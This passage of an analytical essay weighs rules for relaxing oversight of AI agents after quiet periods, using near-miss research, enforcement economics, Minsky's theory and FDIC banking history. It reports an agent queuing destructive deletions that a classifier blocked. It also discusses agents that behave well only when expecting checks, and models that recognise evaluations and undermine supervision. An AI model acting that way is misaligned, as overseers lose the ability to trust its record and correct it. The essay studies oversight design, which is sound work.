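People can also see a problem clearly and still not treat it as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. The manager made the same decisions in all three, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

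In another of their experiments, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage. They seem to have treated the earlier luck as evidence that the danger was smaller.

A blocked command is a near miss of the same kind. Anthropic lists among auto mode's successes a case in which Claude queued deletions that would have stopped AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked them, so a log that counts only harm would not show that the agent had tried to do something very destructive. If the classifier stops 89% of such commands, about one gets through for every eight it blocks. A month with forty blocks and no recorded harm should therefore worry a manager more than a month with no blocks,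 unless the agent did much more work or the classifier was raising more false alarms.

Repeated near misses can also change what people count as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of shuttle booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to them from hot gas. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. That shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage and decided that a certain amount was acceptable. When later flights brought worse damage, they raised the limit. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal on Challenger failed, and all seven astronauts died.

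Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed their organisation's rules. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, but nobody had gone back to the original design and judged the latest damage against it.

Something similar could happen with much less at stake. Suppose the refund agent sometimes pays before it has confirmed the customer's identity. The first time, a clerk logs an incident, investigates and finds that the money went to the right person. After the tenth harmless case, she stops logging them. She still sees every case, so doubling the number of audits might not add any incidents to the record. The company might not learn of the problem until a customer complains that their refund went to a thief.

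## When the system being judged can respond to the rule

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that checks measure an agent's incident rate without changing it. But people and companies often behave differently once they know how a rule will treat them. Economists have studied this in taxpayers and polluting factories since the 1980s. Their work contains the best argument for basing checks on past records, which is that sorting people or companies by record can prevent more violations with the same number of inspections.

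### Two groups of factories

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published a model to explain why many factories complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small, so breaking the rules should usually have been profitable. In his model, the regulator sorts factories into a lenient group and a strict group. A factory caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a factory found complying in the strict group has a chance of moving back.

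Suppose there are 100 factories. Running the filters costs each factory $1,000 a month, the law caps fines at $2,000, and the regulator can afford 18 inspections a month. If the regulator chooses factories at random, the expected fine for leaving the filters off is 18% of $2,000, or $360. That is less than the cost of running them, so an owner who cares only about money will leave them off.

The regulator then tries two groups. It inspects 6% of the lenient group each month and 30% of the strict group. A strict factory that passes an inspection has a one-in-five chance of returning to the lenient group. The expected fine is now $120 a month in the lenient group and $600 in the strict one, so it is still below the cost of complying in both. Over the long run, a factory's options cost the following:

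| Strategy | Where the factory ends up | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | Lenient group | $1,000 |
| Always violate | Strict group | $600 |
| Comply only in the strict group | Half the time in each | $560 |

The factory's cheapest option is to comply only in the strict group. Complying there costs $400 a month more than the expected fine, but it brings a 6% chance of returning to the lenient group. That return is worth about $7,300 to the factory over the long run, so a 6% chance of it is worth about $440.

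About 50 factories are therefore complying at any time, whereas none would comply under random inspection. The regulator still makes only 18 inspections a month, 3 in the lenient group and 15 in the strict one. If it watched a fixed set of 50 factories instead, it would need at least 25 inspections a month to make compliance worthwhile for them.

The threat works only on factories that expect to stay open for a long time. If each factory had a 2% chance of closing every month, returning to the lenient group would be worth too little, and all of them would violate the rules in both groups.

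### The lenient group's clean record

In this example, all the factories in the lenient group are violating the rules while those in the strict group comply, so good standing is a sign that a factory is currently in violation. The regulator's 18 inspections find 3 violations, a rate of 17%, although the true rate is 50%.

Lieberman's worst case for Dodge's sampling plan had the same pattern, with defects appearing only while the inspector was sampling. Here the cost of running the filters is enough to produce this pattern, though critics thought Lieberman's case would take an "evil demon". As in that case, separate figures for the two groups would reveal the problem.

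Real factories have different compliance costs. Under these rules, a factory that can comply for less than $120 a month always complies. One with costs between $120 and $1,080 complies only in the strict group, and one with higher costs never complies. The regulator inspects each factory in the lenient group only about once every 17 months, so it can't easily tell a reliably clean factory from an opportunistic one there.

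Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version of Harrington's scheme that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves factories into the strict group at random and lets them out only after an inspection finds them complying. In the example, it could move 6% of the lenient factories each month without inspecting any of them, and get the same compliance from 15 inspections instead of 18. But it would then have no evidence about the lenient factories, which are half of the total, so the most efficient way to deter violations can be a very poor way to measure them.

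### Greenberg's tax scheme

The economist Joseph Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) had already shown that, in theory, this approach could reduce tax evasion to almost nothing on any given audit budget. In his scheme, most taxpayers belong to a large group that the tax office rarely audits. Anyone caught cheating there is audited every time from then on. Anyone found honest moves to a small group that is audited more often, but where being caught cheating only means returning to the large group.

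A taxpayer who is patient enough cheats in the small group and is honest in the large one. Suppose the office audits half of the small group and 1% of the large group each year. About 2% of taxpayers will then be in the small group, so about 2% cheat, and the office audits only about 2% of all taxpayers. Auditing the large group less often would reduce both cheating and audits.

If people caught cheating pay only the tax they owed, though, honesty in the large group is worthwhile only for someone who values money next year at least 99.99% as much as money now. Fines could make the scheme work on less patient people. Auditors also make mistakes, and each honest taxpayer in the large group whom they wrongly accuse would be audited permanently. The group under permanent audit, which in theory is always empty, would slowly grow.

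Evidence from real enforcement supports keeping some threat of punishment over people with good records. Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied enforcement of the US Clean Water Act and found that an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. This was because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat against them, not because they were more sensitive to punishment. The finding concerns penalties, so it doesn't show how often regulators should inspect infrequent violators.

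The quality of an audit also affects how people respond. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally made people report their taxes more honestly afterwards, but audits by mail sometimes had the opposite effect. Perhaps some taxpayers learned from a letter how little the tax office could see. If so, replacing thorough checks with superficial ones could do more harm than the lower chance of detection alone would suggest.

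### Reputation bubbles

Short records also give a system an opportunity to exploit the rule. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, model a market in which new customers see only a seller's last few deals. In the model, trust in an opportunistic seller can grow even among customers who know he is opportunistic.

Suppose each customer can see a seller's last three sales, and the seller has just cheated someone. The next three customers can see this, but they also know that he has a reason to behave until the bad sale drops out of view, so they buy from him anyway, in larger and larger amounts. The fourth customer sees three honest sales, which is the best record he can have. She places a big order, and he cheats her. Liu and Skrzypacz call the growth in trust a "reputation bubble", because the customers who can see the bad sale profit from this growth at the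 expense of later ones who can't.

Some of the rules for AI agents also count only recent actions. With AWS's 50-action window, a serious mistake by the refund agent in the morning would no longer affect its score by lunchtime, and a manager who started work that afternoon might never hear of it. A short record does prevent old successes from hiding a recent decline. A company could keep that advantage by counting only recent successes but keeping failures on the record for much longer.

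### Random inspections and scheduled reviews

A party that responds to inspections will also respond to their timing. If a restaurant knows the inspector comes every January, it can clean the kitchen in December and neglect it in February. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when a regulator should announce inspections and when to make them unpredictable.

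In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the firm's quality to the public, and the firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Effort raises earnings only if its effect lasts until the next inspection, so the firm has little reason to make an effort just after a scheduled inspection.

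Suppose the effect fades by half each year, and the firm makes an effort only if it expects at least half the effect to remain at the next inspection. With a fixed schedule, the regulator has to inspect once a year. That is just enough to motivate the firm right after an inspection and more than enough for the rest of the year. If inspections instead arrive at random at an average rate of m per year, the expected share of the effect that remains is always:

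m / (m + 0.69)

A decay rate of 0.69 per year halves a quantity in one year. The share equals one half when m is 0.69, so random timing gives the firm enough incentive at every moment with about 30% fewer inspections.

Scheduled reviews are better when the regulator mainly wants information, because random timing sometimes puts a second inspection shortly after the first, when it is unlikely to reveal anything new. Aircraft checks, for example, are scheduled every 400 to 600 flight hours. If the regulator wants both effort and information, Varas and colleagues find that it should leave a firm alone for a fixed "holiday" after each inspection. It should then inspect some firms immediately and put the others in a pool for random inspection, where the chance of an inspection doesn't depend on how long a firm has waited.

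The holiday is a form of relaxed oversight, and its length can depend on the last result. But it follows an inspection that reveals the firm's true quality, and the regulator knows how quickly that quality tends to change. A company that stops checking its refund agent after a month with no observed incidents often doesn't know how good the agent is or how quickly that could change. Its reviewers may have missed incidents, and the next model update could change the agent abruptly.

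Whether inspections should be scheduled or random also depends on what the inspected party's effort achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) finds that scheduled inspections are best when effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best when it mainly delays a breakdown. Preventing incidents is closer to delaying a breakdown, which favors random inspections. But *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that a fixed cycle can achieve the most compliance when the inspected party can also report its own violations. The inspector suspends the cycle while the party is reporting a problem, which could make honesty more attractive.

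### What carries over to AI agents

Deterrence works only on someone who can foresee the consequences of a violation and cares about them, as a factory owner does. An AI agent may have no stake in its permission level, and even if it did, the company using it might replace it within months, much like the factories whose owners expected to close them. Deterrence is more likely to work on the company that supplies the agent. The supplier wants customers to trust its product, so it may test more carefully if a bad record loses it customers. It may also concentrate on whatever the customer's audits measure, as a restaurant does before a scheduled inspection.

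An ordinary fault doesn't respond to incentives. If the refund agent misreads the policy for customers in one country, it will do so just as often under full checking as under light checking. Moving the agent to a strict group can help reviewers find the fault, but the agent won't improve until someone repairs it. Records are still useful, because an agent that has made many mistakes is likely to make more, and reviewers can check it first. But the extra compliance in Harrington's model came from factories changing their behaviour, so a company shouldn't expect the same gain from sorting faulty software into groups.

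The opposite case is a system that behaves well only when it expects someone to check. Its clean record would be uninformative, however long. Suppose an agent caused no incidents when it expected a check but caused them in 1% of its other actions. After 10,000 expected checks with no incidents, the rule of three would put its incident rate at no more than 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the rate in its unchecked work. The calculation assumes that checked actions are typical of all the agent's actions, which is false here, and more checks of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

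OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but artificial tests are easier to recognise than audits of ordinary work. If reviewers choose real actions at random after the agent has finished them, the choice can't have influenced what the agent did. A clean record from such reviews is therefore better evidence than a clean result on a test the agent may have recognised.

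### An agent that asks for help

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) starts from cooperation instead of deterrence. It models people who trust an agent too much or can't keep up with it, but not agents that deliberately work against people. At each step, the agent decides whether to act alone ("play") or refer the decision to a person ("ask"), while the person simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

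| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can't stop an agent that chooses to act alone. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out that power to represent situations where forced intervention would be impractical or impossible. Safety therefore depends on the agent asking when it should.

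Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy doesn't harm the person. It relies on two assumptions:

- **A shared potential.** The agent's expected reward is the sum of a quantity it shares with the person and a part that its own choices can't affect. The same is true of the person's expected reward. Games with this structure are called Markov potential games.
- **Asking is a burden.** The part of the person's reward that isn't shared doesn't fall when the agent stops asking and acts alone.

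Suppose the agent gains by acting alone in some situation where it used to ask, while the person's behaviour stays the same. The agent can't affect its separate part, so the shared quantity must have risen or stayed level. Under the second assumption, the person's separate part hasn't fallen either, so the person is no worse off.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also show that if the agent and the person have any safe way of working together, they have one that uses the least oversight, and neither can reduce that oversight alone without risking an unsafe action. But a designer who specifies a shared reward still has to find out whether the trained agent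 pursues it.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the rewards differ. If each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the person's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is a loss of 40, almost as large as the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of the paper's experiments. This is a worst case, and the agents in a test with unequal costs still learned to avoid all violations.

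The burden assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it rules out a person who benefits directly from being asked, for example because the questions keep her skills sharp or teach her how the agent is changing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry about the loss of those skills. A company that uses approval requests as evidence about its agent also benefits from them beyond the immediate decision.

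Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a grid containing lava that the agent had never seen in training. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so it could only pick a safe move at random. The agent and overseer each learned separately, using the same reward. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, while the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

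In a more realistic test, two language models played the agent and the person in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In risky situations, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer stepped in 99.8% of the time. In safe situations, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. Checks became rare where they weren't needed and stayed near 100% where they were, which is what a good rule for relaxing oversight should achieve. But no people took part, and the researchers had decided in advance which situations were risky. Oversight in those situations also worked whenever the agent asked and the overseer responded, while real reviewers often look at a mistake and miss it.

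The learning also depended on a reward that counted every unsafe action. In the lava experiment, the penalties for asking and overseeing totaled 0.2 and the penalty for a violation was 50, so asking was worth its direct penalty whenever the chance of a violation was above 0.4%. If the reward came from an incident log that missed half the violations, that threshold would double to 0.8%, and the agent would learn to act alone in situations where it should have asked.

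## Why calm periods can build up hidden risk

A rule that relaxes oversight after quiet periods can become dangerous even if the agent never changes its behavior in response. Suppose faults stay in a system until a reviewer removes them, and the company reviews less after every month without an incident. The faults can then pile up as long as none of them causes visible trouble. The best-known theory of how calm periods build up risk is Hyman Minsky's account of financial crises.

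### Minsky's hypothesis

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by how much of their debt their income can cover:

- **Hedge** borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan itself out of income.
- **Speculative** borrowers can pay the interest but can't repay the loan, so they need a new one whenever the old one falls due.
- **Ponzi** borrowers can't even pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell something.

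Three hypothetical landlords each earn $10,000 a year in rent and borrow at 5%. The first owes $80,000 and pays about $7,700 a year, which clears her debt in 15 years. The second owes $180,000. He can pay the $9,000 of annual interest but will have to refinance the whole sum when the loan ends. The third owes $240,000 and has to borrow another $2,000 a year to pay her $12,000 of interest.

All three can have perfect payment records, so a lender who looked only at missed payments couldn't tell the landlord who is paying off her debt from the one whose debt is growing.

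According to Minsky, an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to settle down after a disturbance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify it. He also claims that over a long run of good times, the first kind of economy turns into the second. He calls these claims theorems, and although the 1992 paper doesn't prove them, it describes some of the forces behind the drift. In the simplest version of his theory, total profits equal total investment, so borrowers as a group can keep paying their debts as long as firms keep investing. Banks profit from lending and keep inventing new ways to do it.

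The boom can end when the authorities restrict credit to fight inflation. If interest rates rise to 6%, the landlord who owes $180,000 has to pay $10,800 a year in interest. That is more than his rent brings in, so he becomes a Ponzi borrower without having borrowed any more. Borrowers who can't pay have to sell, and when many sell at once, prices collapse. In this theory, a crisis can start without a war or bad harvest, because borrowers used up their safety margin during the boom.

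### Risk measures that fall in good years

Besides using payment records, many banks estimate their value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that they have only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. One simple rule is for a bank to keep its equity, meaning its own money, equal to its VaR.

Suppose a bank has $10 million of equity, and its recent data suggest a VaR of 5 cents per dollar of assets. The rule lets it hold $200 million of assets, nearly all bought with borrowed money. After a calm year the estimate falls to 4 cents, so the bank borrows more and holds $250 million. Then markets turn rough and the estimate jumps to 10 cents. The bank can now hold only $100 million, so it has to sell $150 million of assets in a bad market, even before counting any losses.

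Leverage is the ratio of assets to equity, and under this rule it equals 1 divided by the VaR per dollar of assets. At the end of the calm year, a 4% fall in asset values would wipe out the bank's equity, whereas before it took a 5% fall. The bank is as safe as it was if the calm reflected a lasting change, but if its data merely covered a lucky stretch, the rule has moved it closer to failure.

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, found that eight large American banks behaved roughly this way. Measures of the banks' risk stayed stable from 2001 until early 2007, then rose sharply. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks cut their average leverage by more than five times its normal variation, while the ratio of value-at-risk to equity hardly changed. The banks were withdrawing credit when the financial system was under the most stress.

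Among five investment banks, a 1% fall in VaR per dollar was associated with only about a 0.4% to 0.5% rise in leverage, rather than the 1% expected under the strict rule. Regulation may explain part of the pattern. According to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, VaR limits were part of the Basel II capital rules, which the big investment banks adopted in 2004.

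VaR also lags changes in risk, because banks estimate it from a window of past data. A measure of risk based on option prices peaked in December 2008, but VaR per dollar of assets peaked about six months later. A trust score based on an agent's last 50 or 100 actions has a similar lag.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that sets its audit rate in proportion to its estimate of the incident rate. At an audit rate of 50%, the company checks one in every two of the agent's actions. If it halves its estimate of the incident rate, it also halves the audit rate and checks only one action in four. A company with a fixed number of reviewers could then double the agent's workload, much as the bank used its lower VaR to borrow more.

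### Believed risk as a running average

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) turns Minsky's idea into a mathematical model of people who use AI to do their thinking. Cognitive debt is the stock of work they produced with AI and couldn't reproduce, check or correct on their own. Their cognitive capital is their unaided ability, and their leverage is the ratio of debt to capital.

Minsky's categories of borrower also apply to people who use AI. A person in the hedge position could do all her work without help. In the speculative position, she can meet today's demands only with AI. In the Ponzi position, the gap between her skills and the demands of her work grows faster than she could close it, even if she practised as much as possible.

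Nobody in the model can observe the true risk of a crisis, such as an AI outage or a confident error in an important task. People estimate it from past crises instead:

new believed risk = (1 − λ) × old believed risk + λ × (1 if a crisis happened, 0 if not)

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. Meng starts the simulation with a believed risk of 30%. With λ at 10%, twenty quiet periods would reduce that to 3.6%, and they would do so whatever had happened to the true risk in the meantime. The rest of the mechanism works like this:

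1. People who think a failure is less likely hand over more of their work to AI.
2. They get less practice, so their own ability declines while their debt grows.
3. Higher leverage makes a crisis more likely.
4. If no crisis happens anyway, believed risk falls again, and people hand over still more.

Eventually believed risk drops below true risk. Meng calls this a "cognitive Minsky moment".

The result depends on people learning naively. Meng acknowledges that Bayesians, who update their beliefs by the laws of probability, wouldn't necessarily lower their estimate of the risk during a quiet period. If they knew that leverage drives the risk, they would allow for the debt that had built up. The paper's introduction therefore overstates what the model shows when it calls the gap between believed and true risk a necessary consequence of rational Bayesian updating.

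The growth in risk also depends heavily on other assumptions. Debt compounds automatically, at 10% per period in the simulation, and the proof leaves out the practice through which people could reduce it. True risk would therefore eventually rise even if nobody's beliefs changed, and falling estimates of risk only speed up the increase. The formula for crisis risk includes leverage and the concentration of the AI market but not the quality of the AI, so a better AI never directly makes a crisis less likely, though it does lead people to rely on it more.

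Meng's graphs come from simulations, not data on real people. The simulations assume 80 quiet periods in a row, which becomes less plausible as the true risk rises. The model is best read as showing how calm periods could mislead people, not as an estimate of how often they do.

### An illustration with latent faults

The same belief rule can drive an audit rate. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

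Suppose the refund agent's company lowers its estimate of the risk by 10% after every quiet period and reduces its audit rate, initially 50%, in proportion. One new latent fault appears each period, perhaps because someone changed the refund policy and forgot to update the agent's instructions. Audits cover a share of the existing faults equal to the audit rate and remove half of those.

At an audit rate of 50%, reviewers remove a quarter of the faults each period. One new fault arrives each period, so the number of faults settles at four. Then a run of quiet periods begins.

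| Quiet periods so far | Audit rate | Latent faults | Faults found per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 30% | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 17% | 6.5 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 10% | 8.9 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 6% | 11.8 | 0.36 |

After 20 periods, the system contains about three times as many faults as at the start, but reviewers find about a third as many as they did then. A manager who looked at either the incident log or the number of faults found would think things were going well.

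If the company then kept the audit rate at 6%, the stock of faults would keep growing towards 33. At that level, reviewers would remove faults as fast as new ones arrived. They would find one fault per period, as they did at the beginning, even though the system would contain eight times as many faults.

Dividing the number of faults found by the audit rate reveals the problem, as it did with incident counts, because the result rises from 2 to 5.9, in line with the stock. But reviewers who find one fault every three periods would need a long time to tell such a trend from chance.

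Under these conditions, if each latent fault has a 1% chance of causing an incident in any period, the chance of at least one incident in a given period rises from about 4% to about 11% over 20 periods. There is still a 26% chance that all 20 pass without an incident.

The same cuts would be harmless if the agent were improving fast enough. If new faults also became 10% rarer each period, the stock would stay at exactly four, because arrivals and removals would shrink together. This is plausible, since AI models have been improving quickly. But the company's rule for updating its beliefs would set the cuts at 10% whether the agent was improving, staying the same or getting worse.

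Comparing these two agents also illustrates Meng's point about Bayesians. Suppose a manager initially thinks the improving agent and the unchanging one are equally likely. Twenty quiet periods have a 45% chance with the improving agent and a 26% chance with the other, so afterwards she should be about 64% confident that hers is improving. Yet her estimate of the chance of an incident in the next period should rise from about 4% to about 6.6%, because she also knows how little anyone has been checking the agent. By contrast, a running average would have cut the believed risk by 88%.

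### What the pattern depends on

The illustration assumes that faults stay until someone removes them, that checking removes them, and that the rule responds only to visible trouble. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes the outcome a great deal.

Many mistakes don't accumulate. If the refund agent mistypes an account number through a random slip, the slip does its damage once and doesn't make another more likely. With one such slip per period, cutting the audit rate from 50% to 6% would raise the number that get through from 0.75 to 0.97 per period, an increase of less than a third that doesn't grow over time. Errors that do accumulate include bugs in unreviewed code, false entries in an agent's memory, and the broad standing permissions that many Claude Code users have written.

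It is an open question how much AI misbehaviour is of the lasting kind. EleutherAI, a research group, has built a model of the work AI does in developing new AI. Some of this work is "uncooperative", which roughly means that it makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to behave the same way. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. But in the model, all misbehaviour carries over to later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today, though it expects it to become more true. If only a fraction of misbehaviour ever carries over, the uncooperative share stays small.

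Audits also matter less when something else removes faults. Suppose customer complaints and routine maintenance removed 20% of the refund agent's latent faults every period. The stock could then never grow beyond five, even if the company stopped auditing. If nobody acts on the audit reports, the audits aren't removing faults, so the company would lose information by cutting them but wouldn't cause a build-up.

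The last ingredient requires faults that take a long time to cause an incident. If each fault had a 20% chance of causing an incident in any period, instead of 1%, four faults would produce at least one incident in 59% of periods. The company would rarely see two quiet periods in a row and would have little reason to cut its audits. A rule that relies on visible incidents therefore works fairly well against faults that cause incidents quickly but fails against slow ones, which are the faults that remain if incidents lead to repairs.

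### How far the comparison with finance holds

Minsky's theory depends on debt and asset prices, which have no direct equivalent in AI oversight. A loan comes due on a set date, whereas a latent fault may sit in a system for years and never matter. Banks that sell in a panic lower the value of what other banks own, but a company that discovers a fault in its refund agent doesn't create faults in other companies' agents. Although nothing in oversight corresponds to a forced sale, failures could still happen together because many companies use the same few models, whose errors may coincide. Meng's formula includes market concentration for this reason.

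The comparison is therefore weakest for the crash and stronger for the calm before it, since people can grow complacent without any financial market. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describe the sequence in industry. An organisation has many accidents, so it introduces close oversight, and accidents become rare. The oversight now seems excessive and expensive, so under budget pressure the organisation cuts training and inspections. The accident rate doesn't rise at once, which makes the cuts look justified. When accidents return, they come so long afterwards that people may not connect them to the cuts.

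Real improvement in AI agents can justify relaxing oversight, but it can also add to hidden risk if it affects only common failures. *Supplement S1* to the paper *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* describes a simulation in which engineers learn from the frequent early failures of, for example, a chemical plant. As those failures become rarer, the regulator perceives less risk, trusts the operator more and accepts smaller safety buffers. With few failures to learn from, the industry also stops revising its safety standards, which go out of date as people put the plant to new uses. A disaster happens when its likelihood outgrows the remaining buffer.

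Similarly, the refund agent could become so good at arithmetic and at reading the policy that hardly anyone is watching it when criminals invent a new kind of fraud. The simulation uses 30 equations and 43 parameters, so it can show that this account is consistent but not that such failures are common.

EleutherAI's results are more encouraging about warning signs. In its model, observed misbehaviour generally rises with actual misbehaviour. Uncooperative AI weakens this signal by undermining supervision but usually doesn't suppress it completely, so a worsening record is good reason for concern. However, every safe path in the model has a dangerous one that looks almost the same. The model also doesn't reduce auditing when few incidents are recorded, as a relaxing rule would, and such a rule would weaken the signal further.

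### Swinging too far the other way

Procyclical oversight also goes wrong after an incident. Suppose one happens after the 20 quiet periods in the table, and the alarmed company starts checking everything. Reviewers who had been finding about one fault every three periods would then find about six in the first period.

The agent is still acquiring one new fault per period, but reviewers are now finding the backlog. This makes the agent seem to have suddenly become much worse, and the company may replace it. By the fifth period of full checking, reviewers find only about 1.3 faults. The agent then seems to have recovered quickly, although it hasn't improved, and this gives the company a reason to relax its checks again.

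A running average also overreacts to bad luck. If the true risk is a steady 4% per period, incidents will occasionally happen even though nothing has changed. With λ at 10%, one incident raises believed risk from 4% to 13.6%, and an audit rate tied to it more than triples. Believed risk then takes about 12 quiet periods to return to 4%, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause of the incident.

Delays make overreaction more likely. Marais and Leveson compare this to steering a ship down a narrow channel. The ship responds slowly to the rudder, so a nervous helmsman thinks his correction has failed and turns the wheel further. The ship then swings too far and heads for the opposite bank. Similarly, a company that tightened its audits and saw another incident the next week might tighten them further, although the second incident could easily come from a fault that existed before the first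 change.

Tightening does less damage here than in banking. When banks cut lending in a crisis, healthy firms lose their credit, but extra audits mostly take time. Some tightening is also correct, because the backlog is real. In the illustration, returning to an audit rate of 50% would reduce the stock from about 12 to about 4.4 within ten periods. Auditing much more than that has drawbacks, because reviewers with too much to read tend to read it badly.

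Companies can also respond to a failure by relying on AI even more, which Meng calls the "false-correction loop". People who have lost practice still have to meet their deadlines, so they use AI to repair the AI's mistakes. A team whose coding agent broke the refund system might ask the agent to fix it and write the tests, because nobody on the team knows the code well enough any more. In the model, this happens when the pressure to keep up output outweighs the value of recovering lost skills.

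A harsh response to incidents can make the record less reliable by discouraging people from reporting them. Marais and Leveson report that when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When the agency later withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth, presumably because pilots stopped reporting many of the near-collisions that still occurred.

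## What happened when checking was cut after quiet periods

Regulators have relaxed safeguards after quiet periods many times, and banking has some of the best records of what followed. It is harder to tell how much of the outcome the relaxation caused, because a bank can fail from a recession as well as from poor examination, and some of the best-studied cuts in checking were made for reasons other than a good record.

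### Free insurance for safe banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, repays depositors when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. From 1993 the FDIC charged riskier banks more, based on their capital and examiners' ratings. A 1996 law stopped it from charging well-capitalised, well-rated banks anything while the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 95% of banks paid nothing over the next ten years.

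This cut did follow from a good record, since the fund had recovered from the previous crisis and each bank needed good ratings to qualify. It removed a premium rather than an inspection, but premiums build up a reserve for bad years and can discourage banks from taking risks.

The ratings did distinguish safer banks from riskier ones. Of the banks that were in the safest group between 1985 and 2000, or would have been if the system had existed, 0.77% failed within five years, compared with 28.84% in the riskiest group. It made sense to charge the safest banks much less, but they still carried some risk. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits without ever having paid a premium. Deposits also grew faster than the fund, which fell from 1.33% of insured deposits at the end of 1996 to 1.21% at the end of 2006, according to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the FDIC's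 history of the 2008 crisis.

In *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, Shaffer had warned early on that the near-zero premium was an overreaction, as the very high premiums before it had been. Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again in 2006, and the agency's chairman, Sheila Bair, said it was "building up the fund in good times". But the same law gave older banks credits for past payments, which covered many of the new premiums. At the end of 2007 the fund still equaled only 1.22% of insured deposits.

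Between March 2008 and the end of 2009, the balance of the FDIC's deposit insurance fund fell from $52.8 billion to minus $20.9 billion as banks failed and the FDIC set money aside for more failures. The FDIC raised premiums and imposed a special charge of $5.5 billion in a quarter when the industry as a whole lost money. The rule was therefore procyclical, since banks that had paid nothing in good years were charged extra when they could not easily afford it. Depositors were still protected, partly because the FDIC made banks pay more than three years of premiums in advance.

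The fund's share of insured deposits slipped during the free decade, but the bigger mistake was to stop charging premiums at 1.25%, a level that was comfortable in ordinary years but far too low for a crisis. In March 2008 the fund held 1.19% of insured deposits, so those deposits came to about $4.4 trillion. Keeping the fund at its 1996 share would have added only about $6 billion, and the balance fell by nearly $74 billion. The FDIC later simulated the years from 1950 to 2010 and found that moderate, steady premiums would have kept the fund positive through both banking crises only if it had held more than 2% of insured deposits before each one. In March 2008, 2% would have been about $89 billion.

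The FDIC also argued that free insurance could encourage reckless lending. This is plausible, but no similar group of banks kept paying, so nobody can say how much it mattered.

### Lighter examinations for well-rated banks

The FDIC also reduced its checking in those years. In April 2002 it introduced a streamlined examination for well-rated banks with up to $250 million in assets and later raised the limit to $1 billion, according to its *Maximum Efficiency, Risk-Focused, Institution Targeted (MERIT) Examinations*. An internal FDIC audit counted 2,290 of these examinations by September 2004. The FDIC's staff shrank by 27% between the start of 2002 and the end of 2006, which the agency attributed to a lower workload after the last crisis ended.

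No insured bank failed between mid-2004 and early February 2007. At the end of 2006, only 50 of 8,681 banks were on the FDIC's list of problem banks, the lowest share since the data began in 1980. Yet loans for buying land and building on it, which are especially sensitive to a downturn, had grown from 4% to 15% of small banks' lending in ten years. From 2008 to 2013, 489 banks failed, almost ten times the number on the list at the end of 2006. The FDIC's *Bank Supervision* acknowledges that the short list had wrongly suggested that risk was at a historic low.

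The risky loans were a kind of latent fault, since borrowers kept paying while property prices rose. But this doesn't prove that lighter examinations caused the failures. The recession was severe, and examiners with more time might have seen the same loans and judged them safe. Most banks also survived, and for many of them a lighter examination probably saved work and did little harm. Throughout, the law required a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for small banks that met certain conditions.

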